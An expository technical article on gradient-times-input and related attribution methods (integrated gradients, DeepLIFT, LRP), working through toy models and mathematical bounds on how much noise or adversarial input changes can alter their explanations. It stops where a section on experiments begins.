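# How reliable gradient-times-input explanations are under noisy and adversarial inputs

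## What gradient-times-input explanations compute

A neural network maps a list of numbers to a score. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a number for each label, while a credit model might take income, debt and age and return a risk. These networks have so many parameters that reading them gives a person almost no idea why a particular input got its score. Attribution methods partly explain a single prediction by giving each input feature a number for how much it mattered. For images, researchers usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes such maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A specialist could use them to check whether the grade was based on the lesions.

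Many of the best-known methods compute how sensitive the score is to each feature, then multiply that sensitivity by the feature's value or by its difference from a reference value. Because the input enters the explanation directly, noise or tampering in the input might carry over too, depending on exactly what the method computes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The model computes a score $f(x)$ from the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The gradient explanation, which many papers call a saliency map, gives feature $i$ the attribution $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes and the others are held fixed. (Some authors take the absolute value.) Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, so feature $i$ gets $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.

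The linear model $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 4x_2 - 3x_3$ shows the difference. Its score for the input $(40, 2, 0)$ is 28.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | −3 | 0 |

$x_2$ matters most and $x_1$ least according to the gradient, whereas $x_1$ matters most and $x_3$ not at all according to gradient × input. Both columns are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, so it identifies which feature to nudge to change the score. Gradient × input measures contribution, and its entries add up to the score of 28, dividing it among the features that produced it.

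*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with two investments. Suppose somebody puts \$100,000 in one that returns 1.05 times the stake after ten years, and \$1,000 in another that returns 10 times the stake. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. The product of gradient and input shows that the first investment produced \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. The paper calls the gradient, which measures sensitivity, a "local" attribution and the product, which measures contribution, a "global" one.

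In a neural network, gradient and gradient × input explanations can be almost uncorrelated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection and a textbook example of chaos. They computed explanations at 500 states and correlated them across methods. The correlations between gradient explanations and the gradient × input group were between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the figure to at most 0.35. The centre of the system's butterfly-shaped path shows why. A tiny change in $x$ or $y$ there determines which wing the state moves to next, so the gradients peak. But $x$ and $y$ are close to zero there, so gradient × input gives them very little. Someone who interprets one explanation as the other will therefore be badly misled even when the inputs contain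 no noise.

### Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP

The gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to the input, where the output can be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU (the rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

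Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input, and then multiplies by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so its average is 0.5. The input differs from the baseline by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The baseline represents an absence of signal, such as a black image or a vector of zeros for text, and a different baseline gives different attributions. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the path, each of which requires one gradient computation.

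*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which gets a similar result in one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference input and records the activation of every unit. For the input under study, it replaces the gradient at each unit with the slope between the unit's two states, which is the change in output divided by the change in input. Chaining these slopes back to the features and multiplying by $x_i - x_i'$ gives the attributions.

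DeepLIFT was developed partly to address a defect that directly affects the reliability of gradient × input. If a unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, its output rises smoothly from zero as $x$ passes 10, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 and gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives a score that rises smoothly with the output.

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. As Ancona and colleagues describe it, the target output starts with "relevance" equal to its own score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its total. A contribution is the feeding unit's activation times the connecting weight. This repeats layer by layer down to the input. A small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by numbers close to zero,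 and this basic version is called ε-LRP. Other versions redistribute relevance by different rules.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP is related to gradients, though it doesn't appear to be. Each unit in an ordinary network forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma(z)$. To get the gradient for a feature, one multiplies the weights and the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ along each route from that feature to the output, then adds the products. ε-LRP does the same calculation with $\sigma(z)/z$ in place of $\sigma'(z)$, then multiplies the result by $x_i$. DeepLIFT, under its standard "Rescale" rule, uses the slope between the reference state and the actual state, then multiplies the result by $x_i - x_i'$.

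For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ and $\sigma'(z)$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, basic LRP equals gradient × input, apart from the effect of the constant $\epsilon$. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, where Higgs and colleagues used a fairly large $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the two still correlated at 0.95. The equality holds for the basic rule, but a variant that passes on only positive contributions correlated with gradient × input at 0.68.

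Integrated gradients also matches them if the network has no biases, a case considered in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021). In a ReLU network without biases, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$, and averaging it along that line changes nothing. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient × input, as does DeepLIFT with a zero reference, so all four methods return the same numbers.

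In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) limit the equality of ε-LRP and gradient × input to networks without biases. The proof by Ancona and colleagues also holds for networks with biases, provided the bias counts as part of each unit's total and receives its own share of the relevance. Biases do, however, break the agreement with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

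| Method | Input multiplier | What it multiplies | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | the gradient at $x$ | nothing in particular |
| Gradient × input | $x$ | the gradient at $x$ | in ReLU networks, the output less the biases' share |
| Basic LRP | $x$ | a gradient with $\sigma(z)/z$ as each unit's slope | the output less the biases' share |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $x - x'$ | a gradient with each unit's slope taken between reference and input | the change in output from the reference |
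| Integrated gradients | $x - x'$ | the gradient averaged along the path | the change in output from the baseline |

The term "input multiplier" for the factor in the second column comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021). Any of the methods can be used without this factor. Integrated gradients without the multiplier, for example, is still a good explanation and gives a smoothed measure of sensitivity.

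The reliability of gradient × input therefore bears on a family of related methods. In a ReLU image classifier, basic LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, so an experiment on one also tests the other. The methods can differ in other networks. With sigmoid units, whose output at $z = 0$ is not zero, $\sigma(z)/z$ grows very large as $z$ approaches zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then failed to give meaningful maps. They also found that DeepLIFT tracked integrated gradients closely in most of their tests, but not in networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM, an older type of text model. Attention layers, the core of today's language models, also multiply activations together, so we cannot assume that results from other networks hold for them without new tests.

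### Why people multiply by the input

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early description of DeepLIFT, introduced gradient × input almost in passing. It reports that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and shows the effect on small photographs. The paper describes the product as a first-order Taylor approximation, a straight-line estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It also proves that basic LRP reduces to gradient × input in networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLUs.

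The DeepLIFT paper presented its method as an improvement on gradient × input. On synthetic DNA sequences, where the correct label depended on two short patterns, gradient × input missed one of them and DeepLIFT found both. The DNA encoding puts a 1 at the letter that is present and 0 at the other three, so multiplying by the input only selects the gradient for that letter.

Gradient-times-input originally appealed to researchers because it produced cleaner pictures than raw gradients. An image classifier's raw gradients look like scattered speckle, while their product with the input looks much more like the object. This might be because the network relied on the object, or simply because the method multiplies the speckle by a photograph of it. Ancona and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

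A better reason is completeness, the property that attributions add up to the output, or to its change from the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that a reader can therefore treat each attribution as a share of that change. This property let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for one molecule in a drug-screening network, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. A bare gradient doesn't support such percentages because its entries need not add up to the output or its change.

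Integrated gradients has this property in general, but gradient × input has it only in special cases, such as the bias-free ReLU networks above. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) includes a toy function that shows how gradient × input can fail. It scores a picture for "study room" as $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the score is 5. If the variables are treated as continuous, gradient × input gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2. These add up to 9 because the method counts the joint effect once for each of the three objects. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives roughly 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, which add up to 5.

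The remaining reason to multiply by the input is to measure each feature's contribution to the prediction, which Ancona and colleagues regard as the more fundamental justification. Such a measure has to account for how much of the feature was present, so its accuracy depends on the reference point used for absence. Shrikumar and colleagues observed in 2017 that gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero input as its reference, whether or not zero means "absent" in the data. It often does for handwritten digits on a black background, but it may not for an X-ray, where dark regions carry information.

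### Noise, altered inputs and measures of change

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) sets out the usual requirement that a small, "possibly malicious" change to the input should not change the attributions much if it leaves the network's decision the same. An explanation is fragile if it changes greatly while the prediction stays nearly the same. This requirement does not cover classic adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. In those cases the explanation should change, because the prediction it explains has changed.

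Random noise from a sensor or from image compression doesn't depend on the network, so it is sensible to measure how far the explanation moves on average. A hospital with a slightly noisy scanner mostly needs to know this average. But an explanation that does well on average can still do very badly in the worst case, which matters when someone alters the input deliberately. An attacker with access to the network can search for the one small alteration that moves the explanation furthest while keeping the label. An auditor who suspects that a company has doctored its inputs to make a model look fair therefore needs to know the worst case.

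The experiments repeatedly use four measures of change. Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation of the original input and $\phi(x + \delta)$ the explanation of the altered input.

Spearman rank correlation measures how similar the ordering of features by attribution is before and after the input changes. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal. It includes every feature, which is a drawback with images because most pixels have attributions near zero, and noise can reshuffle them without altering anything a viewer would notice. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the $k$ highest after the change, so it depends only on the features that stand out.

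The other two measure distance. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a small radius $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, $\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| / \|\delta\|$, among the nearby inputs tested. A value of 5 means that for at least one of these inputs, the explanation changes five times as much as the input does.

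Both formulas require a maximum, but researchers often estimate it from a few random draws. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed max-sensitivity from five random perturbations, none of which changed any input value by more than 0.02. The largest of five random draws can be far below what an adversarial search would find, so a low max-sensitivity estimated this way is evidence of stability under noise but only weak evidence of stability under attack. The distance measures also depend on the scale of the attributions. Doubling every attribution doubles both measures, although the heatmap looks identical. Multiplying by the input changes the overall size of an explanation, so a fair comparison of gradient × input with the plain gradient on these measures requires scaling both to a common size first. Rank correlation and top-k overlap are unaffected by such scaling.

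### Two questions

Whether it is unsafe to rely on gradient × input and related methods under noisy or altered inputs involves two questions: whether these explanations are fragile, and whether multiplying by the input makes them so. The two are easy to confuse, but showing that the explanations are fragile does not show that the multiplication is the cause.

In two of the toy models above, gradient × input changes for different reasons. In the linear model, adding noise to $x_2$ leaves the gradient unchanged but changes gradient × input by four times the noise, so the entire change comes from multiplying by the input. In the unit with a threshold at 10, the gradient jumps by 1, and multiplying by the input turns that into a jump of 10. Relative to the size of the feature, the product's jump is no larger than the gradient's. A real network has thousands of such thresholds, and changing the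 input changes both factors at once.

An experiment that alters an image and finds that the gradient × input map changes drastically shows that the map is fragile, but not whether multiplying by the input causes the fragility. Testing that requires computing the explanation with and without the multiplication on the same inputs and comparing their stability. If the multiplication is the cause, a user can leave it out and accept a map of sensitivity instead of contribution. If the gradient itself is unstable, leaving out the multiplication gives up completeness for little gain in stability.

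## What the mathematics says about the input multiplier

When an input changes, the change in gradient × input is the sum of two parts, one from the gradient and one from the multiplication by the input. This split is exact for any model that has a gradient at both the original and changed inputs.

### Splitting the change in two

Write $g(x)$ for the gradient at $x$, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature. The explanation is $x \odot g(x)$ before the perturbation and $(x+\delta) \odot g(x+\delta)$ after it. Expanding the new product and subtracting the old one gives

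$$(x+\delta)\odot g(x+\delta) - x\odot g(x) = \underbrace{x\odot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)}_{\text{gradient term}} + \underbrace{\delta\odot g(x+\delta)}_{\text{multiplier term}}$$

The gradient term is the change in the plain gradient explanation, weighted by the input. Leaving out the multiplication removes the weights and the multiplier term, but the change in the gradient explanation remains.

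Each term has a simple limit:

$$\|\text{gradient term}\| \le \max_i|x_i| \cdot \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|, \qquad \|\text{multiplier term}\| \le \max_i|\delta_i| \cdot \|g(x+\delta)\|$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the gradient term is never larger than the change in the gradient, and on a dark image it is much smaller. The size of the perturbation limits the multiplier term. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 grey levels, the norm of the multiplier term is at most about 3% of the norm of the gradient at the altered input.

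For a single feature, the comparison comes down to percentages. When the changes are small, the relative change in the attribution is roughly the relative change in the gradient plus the relative change in the feature:

$$\frac{\Delta\phi_i}{\phi_i} \approx \frac{\Delta g_i}{g_i} + \frac{\delta_i}{x_i}$$

When a mid-grey pixel goes from 128 to 136, its value rises by 6%, so the multiplication adds about 6% to its attribution. This is much smaller than the effect of the pixel's gradient doubling or changing sign. The multiplier causes most of the change in attribution when the gradient barely changes, as in a nearly linear model, or when $x_i$ is close to zero.

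Each entry $\delta_i g_i$ of the multiplier term is a linear estimate of how much changing feature $i$ changes the output, so the entries add up to roughly the total change in the output. If an attacker holds the output fixed, the entries therefore sum to nearly zero. Under random noise, entry $i$ has a variance of about the noise variance times $g_i^2$. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how sensitive the output is to feature $i$. So the error that the multiplication adds to a feature's attribution is about as large as the error that noise in that feature adds to the prediction.

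Integrated gradients splits in the same way, with the path-averaged gradient in place of $g$ and $x - x'$ in place of $x$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* bounds how fast attributions can change for smooth models. Suppose the gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in magnitude. Then the attribution of feature $i$ changes at most $M + \tfrac{1}{2}|a_i - b_i|L$ times as fast as the input, where $|a_i - b_i|$ is the full range of the feature. The $M$ comes from the multiplier and the rest from the gradient. Averaging along the path halves the worst case for the gradient term, because a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path moves by only $\alpha\delta$ when the input moves by $\delta$, and $\alpha$ averages one half. The averaging does not reduce the multiplier term. The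 bound can fail for models with ReLU or max units.

### A linear model whose top features swap

The case against the multiplier is clearest in a linear model, where the gradient never changes. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, at both inputs | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Original input | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.85 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | −0.1 | 1.95 | |
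| Altered input | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.60 |
| Gradient × input | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 | |

The perturbation $(-0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ swaps the ranks of the top two features. The gradient term is zero, so the multiplication by the input causes the whole change. How bad the change looks depends on the measure. The attribution vector moves by only 8% of its length, but its Spearman correlation with the original falls to 0.5, and the top-1 overlap falls from 1 to 0.

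It's hard to call the new explanation an error. The first feature lost 10% of its value, and so 10% of its contribution, and the third feature now contributes more than the first. An explanation that still ranked the first feature highest would be wrong about the altered input. The plain gradient doesn't change here, but it would also be the same for $(0, 0, 100)$, where the third feature contributes everything.

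If the perturbation is instead measurement noise and the true values were $(1, 0.1, 3.9)$, the explanation is correct for the numbers the model received but wrong for the measured object. The prediction is wrong in the same way. The errors in the attributions are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and they add up to −0.25, which is the error in the score. A user who knows that the readings are accurate to ±0.1 can work out in advance that the first attribution is uncertain by ±0.2 and the third by ±0.05, so a gap of 0.05 between them is too small to rank them.

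The score moved in this example, so it arguably doesn't meet the definition of a fragile explanation. A slightly different perturbation, $(-0.05, -0.05, 0.1)$, keeps the score at exactly 3.85 and still swaps the top two features, with attributions of 1.9, −0.05 and 2.0. An attacker can therefore use the multiplier to reorder features without changing the output, but only features whose attributions were nearly tied. If no feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$, two positive attributions can swap only if they lie within $\varepsilon(|w_i| + |w_j|)$ of each other, which is 0.25 for the first and third features here.

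The same reasoning covers logistic regression, a common model for credit risk, which applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum: $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $w$ times a single number, so the proportions between the entries never change. Integrated gradients has a closed form for such models, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses as the start of a stability bound:

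$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[\sigma(w\cdot x) - \sigma(w\cdot x')\big]\,\frac{w_i(x_i - x_i')}{w\cdot(x - x')}$$

Each feature's share of the change in output is proportional to $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, as in a linear model. For this class of models, any reordering of the features under gradient × input or integrated gradients comes from the multiplier alone and reflects real changes in the contributions. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, though, the denominator of the percentage shares is close to zero, and a little noise can change every share a lot.

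### A model with a kink

The gradient changes abruptly where the model has a kink. Let $f(a, b) = \max(3a + b,\; a + 3b)$, which a network can compute with a single ReLU, as $a + 3b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$. The two linear pieces meet along the line $a = b$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ where $a > b$ and $(1, 3)$ where $a < b$, so two nearby inputs on either side of the line can get very different gradient-times-input explanations.

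| | At (1.01, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient × input | (3.03, 0.99) | (0.99, 3.03) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (3.03, 0.99) | (0.99, 3.03) |
| Gradient averaged over noise | (2.11, 1.89) | (1.89, 2.11) |
| Averaged gradient × input | (2.13, 1.87) | (1.87, 2.13) |

Neither feature changes by more than 0.02 and the output doesn't change at all, yet the gradient reverses, and so does gradient × input. The gradient term is $(-2.02, 1.98)$ and the multiplier term is $(-0.02, 0.06)$, only about 2% as long, so leaving out the multiplication would not prevent the reversal.

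These explanations are also correct in one sense. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) stress that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity to an infinitesimal change at both inputs. They attribute the fragility to the network. That is fair as a statement about derivatives, but it doesn't much help somebody who wants to know which feature mattered. At $(1.01, 0.99)$ the gradient predicts that lowering $a$ by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.30, but the output falls by only 0.14 because the other half of the function takes over. Lowering $b$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.10. For changes of that size, the two features therefore matter about equally at both inputs, yet the explanation gives one feature three times the weight of the other at one input and reverses them at the other. In the linear model, the swap reflected a real change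 in the contributions, but here there is no comparable change.

Integrated gradients has the same problem, even though it uses gradients from beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. The line $a = b$ runs through the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the path to each input stays on one side of the line, where the gradient is constant and averaging doesn't change it. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same situation in a small ReLU network, where two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge and their paths from the baseline pass through regions with very different gradients.

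A baseline away from the ridge helps. From $(1, 0)$, the path to either input lies almost entirely on the side where $a$ is larger, and the attributions change from $(0.03, 0.99)$ to about $(-0.03, 1.05)$ without swapping. In a ReLU network without biases, however, every kink passes through zero, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline is exactly as fragile as gradient × input.

The local Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as the two inputs move closer together. Between $(1.0001, 0.9999)$ and its mirror image, the gradient still reverses, so the estimate rises from 100 to 10,000. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses max-sensitivity instead of this ratio because max-sensitivity stays finite whenever the attributions do.

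Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input makes the reversal much smaller. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, about 56% of the copies of $(1.01, 0.99)$ fall on the same side of the line as the original and 44% on the other, so the averaged gradient is $(2.11, 1.89)$. The order still swaps between the two inputs, but each entry now changes by 0.22 instead of 2. Wang and colleagues proved that this averaging gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, in which the kink is a gentle bend. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. This limit grows with the largest gradient, shrinks as the noise widens, and doesn't depend on the number of features.

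When the gradient is more stable, the input multiplier accounts for about 15% of the remaining change in the product. This share grows as the gradient changes less.

### Curvature and the number of features

A deep network has a great many kinks and bends. Ghorbani and colleagues describe their effect with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small perturbation,

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx H\delta$$

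In a linear model $H$ is zero, so nobody can attack the gradient. The simplest model in which the gradient changes is again $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where the relative change of each entry is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{g_i} = (w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{\sigma''(w\cdot x)}{\sigma'(w\cdot x)}$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has an effect only through $w \cdot \delta$. If no feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker maximizes $w \cdot \delta$ by moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The small effects then add up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

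That sum grows with the number of features $d$, even though training tends to limit the length of $w$, the root of the sum of its squares. Suppose the length is 1 and all weights are equally large. Each weight is then $1/\sqrt{d}$, and their sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the sum is about 55. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum is about 388. The attacker's effect on the gradient is about seven times as large on the bigger image, although no single pixel changes by more than in the smaller one.

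If random noise moves each feature up or down by $\varepsilon$, most of the effects cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ however many features there are. In this model, the gap between noise and attack therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so a test with random noise becomes a worse guide to what an attacker could do as the number of features increases.

The multiplication adds $\delta_i/x_i$ to the relative change of feature $i$. Pixel values have the same range at any resolution, so this part doesn't grow with $d$, and the extra fragility of large images comes from the gradient. (The exception is preprocessing that scales the whole input to a fixed length. Individual values then shrink as $d$ grows, and a fixed $\varepsilon$ becomes a larger share of them.)

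The one-unit model is an incomplete account of real attacks because its perturbation changes the gradient by the same proportion for every feature, which rescales the gradient without reordering the features. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise attributions to add up to one, so the gradient explanation in this model wouldn't change under their method. The perturbation is also the one that moves the prediction most, which an attacker would want to avoid.

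Ghorbani and colleagues address this gap in their appendix with a two-layer network, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are orthogonal to one another. The gradient is a weighted sum of the $w_j$, and perturbing the input along one of them, $w_k$, changes only that vector's coefficient, which alters the proportions between features. The most effective perturbation is along the weight vector of the unit with the largest $|v_k\,\sigma''(w_k \cdot x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$, that is, a unit with large weights whose slope is changing quickly. Since the output depends on all the units, this direction is generally not the one that changes the output fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 small photographs and describe them as orthogonal. This gives an attacker room to change the explanation while leaving the prediction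 unchanged.

The Hessian argument applies only to smooth models. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the score are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient. In the kink example, $H\delta$ is zero at both inputs even though the gradient reverses between them. Attackers therefore usually compute perturbations on a copy of the network with smoothed ReLUs and then apply them to the original.

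### How far the gradient can turn at a fixed output

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a more geometric result. The inputs that give the same output as $x$ form a surface, like a contour line on a map but with more dimensions, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output fixed has to move along this surface. The more sharply the surface bends, the further a short step can turn the gradient.

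Their theorem puts a number on this. Let $n(x) = g(x)/\|g(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to length one. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. For example, a circle of radius 5 has curvature 1/5, so moving a distance of 1 along it turns the perpendicular by at most 0.2. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ is the parameter of the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a smooth version of the ReLU that approaches it as $\beta$ grows.

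The kink example shows the effect of $\beta$. If a softplus replaces its ReLU, the maximum curvature is about $0.71\beta$. The two inputs are 0.028 apart, so the theorem limits the change in $n$ to about $0.02\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the limit is 0.02, and the gradient goes from $(2.02, 1.98)$ to $(1.98, 2.02)$, which changes $n$ by about 0.02. With $\beta = 100$ the gradient goes from $(2.96, 1.04)$ to $(1.04, 2.96)$. The limit is then about 2, which rules out nothing because two unit vectors can't differ by more than 2.

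The theorem has several assumptions:

- The activations are smooth. For a true ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite and so is the limit.
- The output is exactly the same at both inputs, and the part of the surface near them is in one piece.
- The gradient in the neighbourhood is never shorter than some positive constant. The curvature is the Hessian, taken along the surface, divided by the gradient's length, so where the output is almost flat even a small Hessian can turn the gradient a long way.
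- The explanation is the normalised gradient. If the gradient doubles in length without turning, the theorem counts no change, which suits heatmaps but not attributions that a user wants to add up.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) relaxes some of these assumptions. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, the unnormalised gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs, even if the output changes along the path. The paper also derives a version for ReLU networks, where the bound depends on the weights and on how many kinks the path crosses.

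Neither paper's theorem includes the multiplication, but the split from the start of this section extends the 2019 result to the product of the input and the normalised gradient:

$$\|(x+\delta)\odot n(x+\delta) - x\odot n(x)\| \;\le\; \max_i|x_i|\cdot|\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x+\delta) \;+\; \max_i|\delta_i|$$

With pixels between 0 and 1, the curvature part is no larger than before, and the multiplication adds at most the largest change in any pixel. For a change of 8 grey levels, that limit is 0.03, compared with a limit of 2 for the change in the normalised gradient.

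These are upper limits, and a high limit doesn't prove that an explanation is fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar formula in their own paper and say that such bounds are rarely tight. Still, measurements mostly support the prediction that the multiplication adds little sensitivity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports attacks on both explanations for ordinarily trained image classifiers. The two were almost equally sensitive in most of the classifiers, with one large exception where the plain gradient was about five times as sensitive as the product.

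### Features at zero and close to it

The limits so far apply to the explanation as a whole, so the scores of single features can still be misleading. If $x_i = 0$, gradient × input gives feature $i$ a score of zero whatever the gradient is. A black pixel therefore scores zero even if the network depends heavily on its being black. When the multiplier is the input's difference from a baseline, any feature equal to its baseline value scores zero, which affects black pixels under a black baseline and white pixels under a white one.

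Gradient × input gives a feature a score of zero whenever the feature's value is zero, whatever its gradient. That score is very stable as long as the feature stays at zero, but this stability doesn't show that the explanation is good. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that a constant explanation has the lowest possible max-sensitivity but may be meaningless. On a handwritten digit with a black background, gradient × input discards the gradient over most of the image, and part of its stability there comes from leaving those pixels out.

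When noise makes a black pixel's value nonzero, the gradient there affects the attribution again. If the gradient is 50 and noise raises the pixel's value from 0 to 0.02, the attribution rises from 0 to 1. The relative change is infinite, but the absolute change is $\delta_i g_i$, the same as for a bright pixel with the same gradient and noise. In a milder case, the attribution of the linear model's second feature doubled from −0.1 to −0.2 but remained by far the smallest of the three in magnitude. Such errors matter little to a reader who looks only at the strongest features, but they matter more to one who compares ratios between weak features, and they can lower the Spearman correlation.

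A little noise can reverse the sign of an attribution. Many pipelines standardise each feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so ordinary values lie close to zero and noise can easily change their sign. If the values follow a normal distribution and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3% of features change sign. Their attributions change sign too, even when the gradient stays the same. A heatmap that shows evidence for a label in red and evidence against it in blue would change colour at those features, though only faintly unless the gradient there is large.

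The multiplication can also make two explanations look more alike than their gradients are, because both contain the same image. If the gradients before and after a perturbation are unrelated sets of normally distributed numbers, their absolute values have a correlation of zero. Multiplying both gradients by one image whose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 raises the correlation between the absolute values to about 0.30. The correlation rises because both maps tend to be brighter where the image is bright, even though the network is no more stable. A correlation of 0.30 between two such maps could therefore come entirely from the image.

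## Experiments with inputs altered to change the explanation

The bounds above are usually too loose to predict what happens in a trained network, so researchers search for adversarial inputs that change the explanation.

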